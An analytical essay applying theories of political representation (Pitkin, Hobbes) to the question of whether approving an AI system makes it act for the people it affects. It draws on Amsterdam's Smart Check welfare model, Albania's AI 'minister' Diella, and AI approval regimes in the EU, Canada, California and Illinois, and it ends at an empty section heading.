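# Does Authorising an AI System Make It Represent the People It Affects?

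## The question and the terms it needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, following the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, defines political representation as the activity of making citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives present in public policy-making. Elected legislators are the familiar case, but charities, unions and civil servants also speak or act for absent people, and theorists disagree about what entitles them to do so. The argument now extends to AI systems, because governments use them to help decide who gets a benefit or whom an inspector visits. Such a system normally goes through one or more approval procedures first. An approval procedure is any formal step that clears an AI system or its output for use, such as licensing, certification, an audit, an official's sign-off or the assignment of staff to oversee it. Whether passing these steps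 makes a system represent the affected public, meaning the people whose interests its decisions alter, depends a good deal on how one defines representation.

### A welfare model in Amsterdam

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by a newsroom that obtained the code from the city, explains how it worked. The model computed a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then request the applicant's bank statements, summon her to a meeting or visit her home, but the flag did not itself mean rejection.

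The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists completed data protection and human rights impact assessments. But the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The city went ahead and ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023. In November of that year, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

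Suppose a woman applied for benefits during the pilot, the model flagged her file, and she asked the city whether the model was deciding on her behalf. An official could show her that the assessments and approvals were all in order. How fully this answers her question depends on what she means by it.

She might want to know whether the law and the city's own rules allow the city to use the system. The approvals bear directly on this. An authorisation is an act by which one party gives another the standing to do something. An authorisation that only makes an act allowed is a permission. A building permit, for example, lets the owner build, but the house is still the owner's doing and not the town's.

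Or she might doubt that the city's power over her is legitimate, meaning rightful, and complete paperwork does not settle that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, told the journalists that Amsterdam had used every tool the field of responsible AI recommends and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do next. The Participation Council similarly thought the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent.

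Taken literally, though, her question is about representation, meaning in whose name the model acts. Power can be rightful without being exercised in the name of the person subject to it. A tax inspector may have every right to audit a shopkeeper, but nobody would call him the shopkeeper's representative. Conversely, Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, spoke for applicants but had no power over their files. A mandate is an authorisation to act in someone's name, so that the act counts as theirs, and the applicant wants to know whether anyone holds one from her. Perhaps the city could rightly score her application only if somebody who represented her had agreed to it. Legitimacy would then depend on representation, but that claim needs an argument, because it does not follow from the meaning of the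 words.

The word "represent" has a further ambiguity that is easy to miss when discussing software. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, distinguishes acting for others, as elected politicians do for their voters, from portraying something as something, as a picture does. Smart Check represented applicants in the second sense. It portrayed each applicant as a set of data points, including her assets, her earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and combined these into a degree of risk. A portrait can be accurate without the painter acting for the sitter, so better data would make Smart Check's portrayal more accurate but would not answer the applicant's question.

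### Pitkin's four views

Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point for sorting theories of representation. She studied how people use the word and found four views of representation, each focused on a different fact about the representative.

The formalistic view looks at institutional arrangements and has two parts, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is how a representative gets her position, for instance by election or appointment. Accountability is what the represented can do afterwards. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, distinguishes two meanings of accountability: the representative may have to explain what she did and why, or the represented may be able to punish or remove her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, neither part gives a standard for judging how well a representative behaves. One can ask only whether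 she holds her position properly and whether anyone can sanction her. (Some theorists have taken authorisation to be the whole of representation, a position Pitkin criticised.) Applying the formalistic view to the Amsterdam case means looking for the act that gave the model, or the department that ran it, standing to act for applicants, and for any way an applicant could get an explanation or have the model withdrawn.

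On the symbolic view, a representative stands for people as an emblem does, to the extent that they accept her. Applicants would have to accept the model, Smart Check, as standing for them. The best evidence available is van der Vliet's recollection of the Participation Council, "Everyone was against it". It is imperfect because the council was judging whether the city should use the model, and members could have approved of it as a sensible tool without regarding it as their emblem.

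On the descriptive view, a representative should resemble the people they represent in appearance, interests or experiences. A model has no experience of poverty, so any resemblance would most likely be in its data. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports notes that more than half of the training data was labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. The people in the data therefore did not closely resemble the people the model would score.

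On the substantive view, whether something represents people depends on whether its actions serve their interests. Smart Check would therefore represent applicants to the extent that its outputs left them better off. The city expected this to happen, projecting fewer needless investigations and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection. The results are disputed. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased during the pilot, while the chance of finding an application that deserved one barely changed, and that women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, is more favourable. It reports that, in the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both comparisons are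 limited because, by Lighthouse's account, the model took over the first screening throughout the pilot, so there were no caseworkers' results from the same months to compare with its own.

Even if nobody disputed the figures, someone would have to decide what an applicant's interest is. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. In an early version of the model, this was 17.68 per cent for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70 per cent for Dutch applicants, so the model treated foreigners worse by this measure. The false discovery rate, which divides the number wrongly flagged by everyone flagged in the group, was worse for Dutch applicants, at 39.60 per cent compared with 33.33 per cent for foreigners. The city preferred the first measure mainly because unfounded investigations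 do harm, but it was still choosing between conceptions of what applicants are owed. Pitkin allows that interests may be subjective (what people want) or objective (what is good for them whatever they want), and there is no agreed way to establish the objective kind.

Pitkin never explained how her four views fit together, and a representative can satisfy one without satisfying another. Even a properly appointed representative may serve people badly, and someone may serve them well without being appointed. Pitkin described representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A responsive representative need not follow every instruction, but the wishes of the represented must be able to affect what happens. Amsterdam's record on responsiveness is mixed. The city cut the number of variables and dropped age from the model after the Participation Council's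 comments, but carried on when the council asked it to stop.

### Being treated as a representative, and being a democratic one

Plenty of people represent others in fact without anyone having chosen them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, argues that a person or group becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for others, for example by inviting them to stand in for a group or by relying on their word about what its members want. This is de facto representation, and it can come about rightly or wrongly, even without the representative's knowledge. Amsterdam's officials gave the Participation Council this status when they sought its view as that of welfare recipients. They do not seem to have given it to Smart Check, which they consulted about files and not about anybody's wishes. An official who asked a chatbot what welfare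 recipients want, and made plans on the strength of the reply, would come much closer. (Salkin defines the role for individuals and groups, so its extension to software is a further step.)

Democratic representation must also meet democratic standards, such as control or acceptance by the constituency (the people the representative is taken to speak or act for). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some acts of representation inside a democracy fall short of this, and cites Henry Richardson's work on the undemocratic ways bureaucrats can represent citizens. Standards other than elections are possible. Laura Montanaro holds that self-appointed representatives, such as the charity Oxfam when it presses governments for fair trade rules on behalf of the world's poor, can represent people in a way we would recognise as democratic, though they do not always do so.

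Distinguishing the two kinds of representation lets us ask clearly whether authorisation is necessary or sufficient for representation. It is necessary if nobody can represent a group without it, and sufficient if whoever receives it represents the group from then on, however they behave.

Theorists' answers depend on the kind of representation they mean. Salkin holds that someone becomes a de facto representative when an audience treats them as one, so authorisation is unnecessary. She also holds that only a representative whom the group has authorised can make concessions on its behalf. Iris Marion Young described democratic representation as a process that keeps moving between moments of authorisation and moments of accountability. On her account an initial authorisation could not suffice, because the process is democratic partly because of what comes later. All of these writers mean authorisation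 of a representative by, or at least for, a constituency. The approvals in Amsterdam came from officials, a commission and a consulting firm, which raises the separate question of whether the people who authorise a system are the people it affects.

### Three roles for an AI system

So far, "the model" has meant whatever might be doing the representing, which is too vague. An AI system can hold at least three positions in government, and approval means something different in each.

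An AI system can be the instrument of an office. The city describes Smart Check this way in its Algorithm Register entry, which states that there is "no automated decision-making". One employee checks whether a flagged application merits investigation, another investigates it, and a third, in a different department, makes the final decision. If that description is accurate, the applicant's question becomes whether the office acts for her and whether the tool changes how it acts. But Smart Check's designers meant it to eventually replace the caseworker who made the first selection, so it would take over part of an official's judgement.

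An AI system can also hold an office itself, or come close to doing so. Theodore Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University, which found that 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75 per cent in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. The closest thing to a trial came in Britain's 2024 general election. *Britain's first AI politician claims he will bring trust back to politics*, in The Conversation, describes how a human candidate named Endacott stood with an AI persona, AI Steve. Constituents would have used the persona to steer his votes in Parliament by majority. Endacott himself would have held the seat, so the persona would have been an unusually powerful instrument but not quite a member of Parliament.

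A third possibility is the AI delegate, an agent that states or acts on one person's views in a collective decision. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed that each citizen program an agent with their own political preferences, and that these agents negotiate with one another and write legislation (Interaksyon, *Could AI replace politicians?*). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a possible proxy that would track every issue on the ballot and vote for its owner in real time. However, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) should be kept out of formal democratic decisions, including the representation of voters.

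Who gives the approval depends on the AI's role. A citizen who sets up her own delegate gives it instructions and can presumably withdraw them, which looks at least like a mandate from her. An AI office-holder would need something like an election or an appointment, and one could then ask whether it should follow its constituents' expressed preferences or its own judgement of their good, as theorists have long asked about human legislators. In the case of Smart Check, the city gave the approvals for its own tool. The woman whose file it flagged took no part in them, and any mandate from her would have to come indirectly, through the council she helped to elect and the laws under which the welfare department works.

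## What an act of authorisation transfers

The welfare applicant in Amsterdam never instructed anyone to score her file. If the city still acted in her name, an earlier authorisation, by her or by people entitled to decide for her, must have made that so. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of how authorising someone could do this. He wanted to explain how a crowd of separate people could come to have a ruler whose acts were also their own. Quentin Skinner (2007) points out in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* that Hobbes's chapter on the subject has no counterpart in the earlier versions of his political philosophy.

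### Authors and actors

Hobbes begins chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, with the theatre. The Latin *persona* meant the outward appearance of a man on the stage, and sometimes just the mask. Hobbes uses "person" for anyone who speaks or acts, for himself or for someone else. A speaker or actor is a natural person if people take his words and actions as his own, and an artificial person, such as an attorney or a deputy, if they take them as another's.

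When the people whom an artificial person represents "own" what he says and does, Hobbes calls him the actor and each of them an author. Hobbes compares owning actions to owning goods, and defines authority as the right to do an action. Someone acts by authority when he acts "by commission, or license from him whose right it is".

Suppose a merchant wants to sell a ship in a distant port and commissions its captain to do it. She has the right to sell, and the commission lets him exercise it. When he signs the contract, the sale binds her as if she had signed it herself. Authorisation therefore transfers something in each direction: the captain gets the use of the merchant's right, and the merchant gets ownership of the captain's act and its consequences.

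The merchant owns only what the captain does within the terms of his commission. If she told him to sell the ship and he also sells the cargo, she does not own the sale of the cargo. A buyer who deals with him without checking his commission does so, Hobbes writes, "at his own peril". If the captain invented the commission, the contract binds only him, "there being no author but himself".

Hobbes uses the same ideas to explain the state. Each person in a multitude agrees with every other to authorise one man or assembly, on condition that the others do likewise. This grant has no limits, so every subject, including those who voted against the ruler, is an author of whatever the ruler does for the common peace and safety. Hobbes therefore calls a rebel whom the ruler punishes for trying to depose him "author of his own punishment".

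### Whether a machine could be the actor

Hobbes also says that people can represent things. A rector can "personate" (act in the name of) a church, and an overseer can personate a bridge, for instance by obtaining what it needs for its upkeep. But the bridge cannot be an author, so the overseer gets his authority from its owners or governors. Hobbes concludes that nobody could personate a bridge before civil government existed. He treats pagan gods the same way. Officials held property and spoke in the name of an idol, but the state gave them their authority, because "an idol is nothing".

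In these examples a human acts on behalf of a thing. An AI system that represented people would reverse the roles, with the thing acting and the humans as authors. Hobbes does not discuss this case, and one can read him as allowing it or as ruling it out.

Hobbes's definition of a person leaves some room for an AI system to represent someone, because it depends on how people regard words and actions, which they can attribute to someone "truly or by fiction". A legislature could make a program's replies count as the welfare office's replies. The office would then own them, and the definition does not require whatever produces the words to understand them.

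On the other hand, Hobbes's actor can have obligations of his own. If he has promised to obey the author, then the author, not the actor, does wrong when the actor carries out a wrongful command. If his authority turns out to be false, the contract he made binds him alone. A program cannot make such a promise, and it has no money to honour a contract. If it exceeds its commission, Hobbes's rule would place the obligation on the program, which cannot be held to it. That is a good reason to treat a program as an actor's instrument, like a letter or a seal, and to look for the actor among the people who use it.

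Hobbes describes sureties, people who agree to perform a contract if another party does not. An insurer might act as a surety for the program. This would reduce the difficulty about obligation, but the authority would still have to come from a human or a body of humans with a right to lend it. On either reading, a machine cannot supply the authority for its own acts or for anyone else's.

### Pitkin's objection and the reply to it

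Hanna Pitkin thought that accounts like Hobbes's make representation depend entirely on the initial grant of authority. On such accounts, what the representative then does counts as representing if and only if it falls within the grant. Nobody can represent people badly, so a ruler who is cruel to a subject represents him just as fully as one who protects him. Pitkin therefore complained, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that these theorists have no standard for judging a representative's behaviour.

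People have standards for their representatives. A voter who says that her member of parliament does not really represent her usually knows that he won the seat. She means that he ignores what she needs or wants, but the authorisation view implies that she is confused. The view has an equally odd result for Smart Check in Amsterdam. Even if the applicants themselves had authorised the system, it would have represented them no better with an error rate of 1 per cent than with one of 50 per cent, as long as the city used it for the agreed purpose.

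A defender of the authorisation view can reply that who represents a person and how well he does it are separate questions. Some theorists do separate them, as the encyclopedia notes. Suppose a lawyer negligently misses a deadline and his client loses her case as a result. He was still her lawyer, which is why his mistake counts against her and why she has a complaint against him. Neither would make sense if his negligence had ended his representation of her. Authorisation explains why the case he lost was hers, while his professional duties explain why he was wrong to lose it that way.

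The defender can add that a grant can include standards. Hobbes says that when people limit their representative, "none of them owneth more than they gave him commission to act". The merchant could authorise a sale only at or above a minimum price, and a captain who sold for less would no longer be acting for her. But this standard determines only whether a captain represents her. A captain who barely reaches the minimum and one who gets twice as much represent her equally, although she would prefer the second.

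Another possibility is to select a representative carefully enough that the selection is evidence of how she will behave. Jane Mansbridge describes a "selection model", in which people pick a representative who already has her own reasons for doing what they want, and then spend less effort on watching and punishing her. Testing an AI system before using it is somewhat similar. However, in Mansbridge's model the represented select the representative, and she still owes them an explanation of her reasons. Good test results may also be evidence of how a system will behave without showing that it acts in anyone's name.

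I think the defender can still separate the two questions despite Pitkin's objection, but only by accepting a more modest view. Authorisation can settle whose act something is, but it is not sufficient for representation in the fuller sense that Pitkin defended, because it cannot show that the act serves the people who gave the authorisation or that their wishes could have changed the act. Even whose act it is depends on what kind of authorisation they gave.

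### Permission, mandate and ratification

Hobbes mentions "commission" and "license" together, but they do different things. A licence permits someone to act without making the act the licensor's. If a licensed driver hits a gatepost, that is her act and not the licensing office's. The same is true when the person giving permission has a right of his own to share. If a farmer lets walkers cross his field, the walk is still theirs. Hobbes's phrase is therefore too broad to pick out representation, since the walkers also have a licence from the man whose right it is.

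A power of attorney is a mandate. If a woman moving abroad authorises her brother to sell her flat, his signature on the contract of sale binds her. She can set a minimum price or an end date, and he has no power over her car unless she includes it.

Some jobs need both kinds of authorisation. A chauffeur has a licence from the state, which makes his driving legal, and instructions from his employer, which mean he drives on the employer's behalf. Having one does not mean he has the other. He keeps the licence if his employer dismisses him, and if the state withdraws it, his employer's instructions do not make his driving legal.

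Ratification is authorisation given after the act. A dealer buys a painting in a collector's name without being asked. At first he alone is responsible for the purchase. If she learns of it and decides to keep the painting, the deal becomes hers, as if she had authorised it from the start. This counts as ratification only if she knows what he agreed to and is free to refuse. Hobbes allows something similar for children and people who have lost their reason. They become authors of what a guardian does for them only if they later gain or recover their reason and "judge the same reasonable".

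Ratification could give an AI system a mandate after the fact, but only under demanding conditions. An applicant in Amsterdam would have had to find out that the model had flagged her file and then accept this as done on her behalf. Failing to complain about a model she had never heard of would not count as ratification. Voters who re-elect a government that uses the model come a little closer to ratifying its use, but they are choosing between parties on many issues, and most of them may not know that the model exists.

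### From "it was approved" to "it acts for us"

With these distinctions, one can check the inference from approval to representation. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. A public body approved the system.
2. By approving the system, the body authorised it.
3. Whatever a body authorises acts in that body's name.
4. The body acts in our name.
5. Therefore, the system acts in our name.

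The argument seems to work because steps 2 and 3 both use "authorise", but the word must mean something different in each. Step 2 is true if authorising means giving permission, which is what approving a system ordinarily does. Step 3 is true only if authorising means giving a mandate, and under that meaning step 2 needs evidence beyond the approval itself.

Being authorised by a body that acts in our name is not enough to make someone act in our name. For example, a public body that acts in our name licenses drivers, but that does not mean every licensed driver drives in our name.

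Step 4 can also be false, since a public body may receive its own authority through several offices, and "we" may not include the people the system affects. Even if step 4 is true, the conclusion requires that the body be allowed to pass on its mandate. It may not be, just as the brother with the power of attorney may not be allowed to hand it to a friend.

A further legal act could repair the argument, such as a statute providing that the system's outputs count as the office's decisions. If the office acts in our name, those outputs would then be made in our name too. But the conclusion would depend on the statute and the office's own mandate, not on the approval. Approval may not even be necessary for a decision to count as the office's. If a clerk calculates a benefit with a spreadsheet that no one has approved, the letter she sends is still the office's decision, although the office may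 have broken its own rules in making it.

### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

As far as the record shows, no chatbot has yet won an election. Lechterman mentions Alisa, which challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM, which developers in New Zealand built with similar intentions, and notes that no such candidate had won. Albania seemed to put an AI system in office without an election. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella ("sun") as a minister in his new cabinet. According to Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*, he said it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free".

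Diella was already the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, a Java News report on the later court case, reproduces the government's web page about Diella. The page credits the assistant with 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and with digitally sealing 36,000 documents. It gives the assistant's title as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

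President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 members on 15 September, and Diella was not one of them, as DW reported in *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Two decrees do mention it: number 331 of 12 September, which appointed Rama prime minister, and number 333 of 15 September, which appointed the cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". So Rama, not Diella, received the authorisation. In Hobbes's terms, Diella's position was closer to the bridge's than to the overseer's.

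Rama therefore answers for Diella. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) oversees the system and handles the day-to-day work, according to Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials in an investigation into alleged corruption, reportedly involving public tenders. The allegations remain unproven, but they are a reminder that a tool meant to keep corruption out of tenders depends on the people who run it.

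On 18 September 2025 Rama gave the floor in parliament to a video of the avatar, which said "I may not be human, but I am constitutional" and "I serve the people who wrote the constitution." These two sentences repeat the slide from step 2 to step 3. If Diella were constitutional, that would show at most that the government may use it. The claim to serve the people suggests that it acts for them, which is a representative claim and needs separate support. Channels TV noted that it was unclear who had written the speech. If the government wrote it, the government was speaking through a mask, in Hobbes's theatrical sense, and vouching for its own arrangement.

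Diella's face and voice were those of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor. She says in a lawsuit that she signed a contract in December 2024 allowing their use in the e-Albania assistant for one year, and that nobody told her the avatar would become a minister. The government says the claim has no basis. The case is about her likeness and personal data, so it will not decide whom Diella represents, but it illustrates the limits of permission. Strangers now call her "Minister Diella". As the media scholar Mark Marku told Shehu, licensing an image does not transfer a person's beliefs or values. The words of the speech in parliament would not have been Bisha's even if her contract had covered it.

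Sali Berisha, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, asked "Who will control Diella?", called it unconstitutional and promised to go to the Constitutional Court. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister must be a physical person because ministers are accountable to citizens, "something no algorithm can be". Thirty-nine of the party's members of parliament then asked the court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law.

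### What the Constitutional Court decided

The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. According to its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), it considered three possible grounds for hearing the case. The court can review general legal rules, but these provisions concerned a single official. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but this group of members was neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can also review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that the case involved no such office-holder. The decrees therefore stayed in force, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

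The full reasons, published on 9 November, say more about Diella's status. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet or an official of any constitutional body. It described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, which helps to process data in public procurement. (A passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) contains the verb *përfaqëson*, which usually means "represents". Here it means that the program does not constitute a real person, so the court was not discussing political representation.)

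The court made a limited ruling on Diella's status, without examining the merits of the opposition's complaint. The finding was more than a passing remark, because the court relied on it in refusing the eligibility ground. One judge who agreed with the result thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rules, since the members of parliament had not raised the other grounds. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that he also worried about the effect on future access to the court.

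The court held more generally that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The body or official given the power by law remains responsible for anything done with AI, and officials cannot use the technology as an excuse. If that is right, no approval procedure in Albania could by itself give an AI system a public mandate. If a tender were decided with Diella's help, the decision would be the responsible official's, and whether it was made on behalf of Albanians would depend on that official's authority.

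There may not be any such decisions yet. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. Parliament adopted the government's programme in September 2025, in a vote that the opposition boycotted. The lack of evidence also makes it hard to argue that this vote ratified Diella's acts, because nobody had shown parliament a tender decision to adopt.

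The ruling leaves open what would happen if a president actually appointed an AI system to the cabinet. Two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have decided the case on its merits. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised. In their view, even a properly signed appointment would fail, because an AI system cannot bear a minister's responsibility.

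## What licences, conformity assessments and audits certify

Few AI systems get decrees like Diella's. Most come into use through approval procedures that legislators or regulators wrote for many systems at once, and the people who run these procedures sign documents stating quite precisely what they have approved. A legislature could in principle write a procedure that gives a system a mandate as well as permission, and the legal texts show whether any has.

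### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to complete a conformity assessment before selling them or putting them into service. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under their own name, so a city that builds its own model is a provider. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

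An annex to the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems are normally high-risk. In seven of them, including education, employment, policing, migration and access to public benefits, the provider assesses its own system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks its design and development process. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, without needing an outside body's approval.

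Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have fallen under these rules, because the annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. The city stopped its pilot before the Act existed, but if it had launched the model under the Act, it would have certified a model that it wanted to use itself.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider that has applied the official technical standards may assess itself or go to a notified body, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* shows. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. A provider that has not applied the standards must use a notified body. It can normally choose any notified body, but if the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance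 authority carries out the assessment instead. The assessor examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation and, under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, continues to monitor the quality system afterwards.

Under these procedures, the provider must consider the risks the system poses to affected people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but nobody has to consult those people.

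The EU AI Act addresses affected people more directly in Article 27, which requires some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assess its impact on fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies, providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need its approval. A non-binding recital suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups.

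None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the eight areas, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament endorsed the package on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

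### Canada's impact levels

In Canada, federal departments are subject to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* when they use any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists assessing a benefit application and launching an investigation into someone's conduct as examples of such decisions. The directive protects people inside and outside Canada, so it covers a visa applicant in Manila who may never be able to vote in a Canadian election.

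The senior official responsible for the programme starts by completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a weighted questionnaire about the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The score places the system at one of four levels, from level I, for decisions that have little or no impact and are easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions with very high, irreversible impacts. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, and adopting them does not lower the level. If it did, a department could avoid the requirement to provide safeguards by promising enough of them.

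Approval depends on the level too. As the directive stood in April 2024, a system at level I or II needed no approval to operate. At level III the deputy head, who is the department's most senior civil servant, had to approve it, and at level IV the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, had to do so. The gravest systems therefore went to elected politicians. A system with moderate effects on people, at level II, could start work without anyone above the programme agreeing to it. (The government has since worked on the wording, as its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows, so details may differ now.)

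From level II upwards, the department must also get a review from outside experts and publish it or a plain summary. The experts can come from universities, other government bodies, non-governmental organisations or a contractor. The department chooses them itself, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department must also test the data and the model for bias and consult its lawyers.

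The directive gives affected people, whom it calls "clients", notice that a system will take part in the decision (except at level I), some kind of explanation, and information about how to challenge the result. These protections are real, but they all concern what a client learns or can do about her own case. The directive does not require the department to consult clients before seeking approval.

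### Auditing in California and Illinois

The American state laws of 2026 mostly approve or regulate auditors and leave them to assess the AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two such laws in California on 9 September.

Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an "independent verification organization". The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 2028 to write the application rules. The agency must consider whether the applicant has technical expertise, sound methods and independence from the companies it assesses. The auditor may charge those companies market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Designation means the agency thinks the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

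*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accurately describes the law as a framework for third-party assessments of AI safety, but the assessments are voluntary. The law also states that it is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not settle the case.

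Earlier drafts of the bill went much further. In one version recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations chosen by the Attorney General would have certified the AI models themselves. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature dropped both provisions.

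AB 1405, the companion law, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its methods. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor also signs a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, which is separate from what the report finds about the system. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, so the state does not vouch for the auditors or the systems they audit.

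Illinois requires a handful of AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit rule the first such requirement in the United States.

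The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has kept to its own plan. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this and related duties. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of dangerous behaviour by a model. A woman's loss of benefits because of a model's mistake falls far outside this definition, so a developer with a clean audit could still sell a model that routinely misjudges welfare files.

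The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Anyone can report a safety incident to the state, but officials must review reports from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so private citizens cannot sue under it. Legislators also adjusted the bill after hearing concerns from the AI company Anthropic, among others, about the auditors' qualifications and the content of audits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The companies under audit therefore had a say in the terms, though it is not improper for a company to comment on a law that will bind it.

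### A voluntary accord, and the procedures compared

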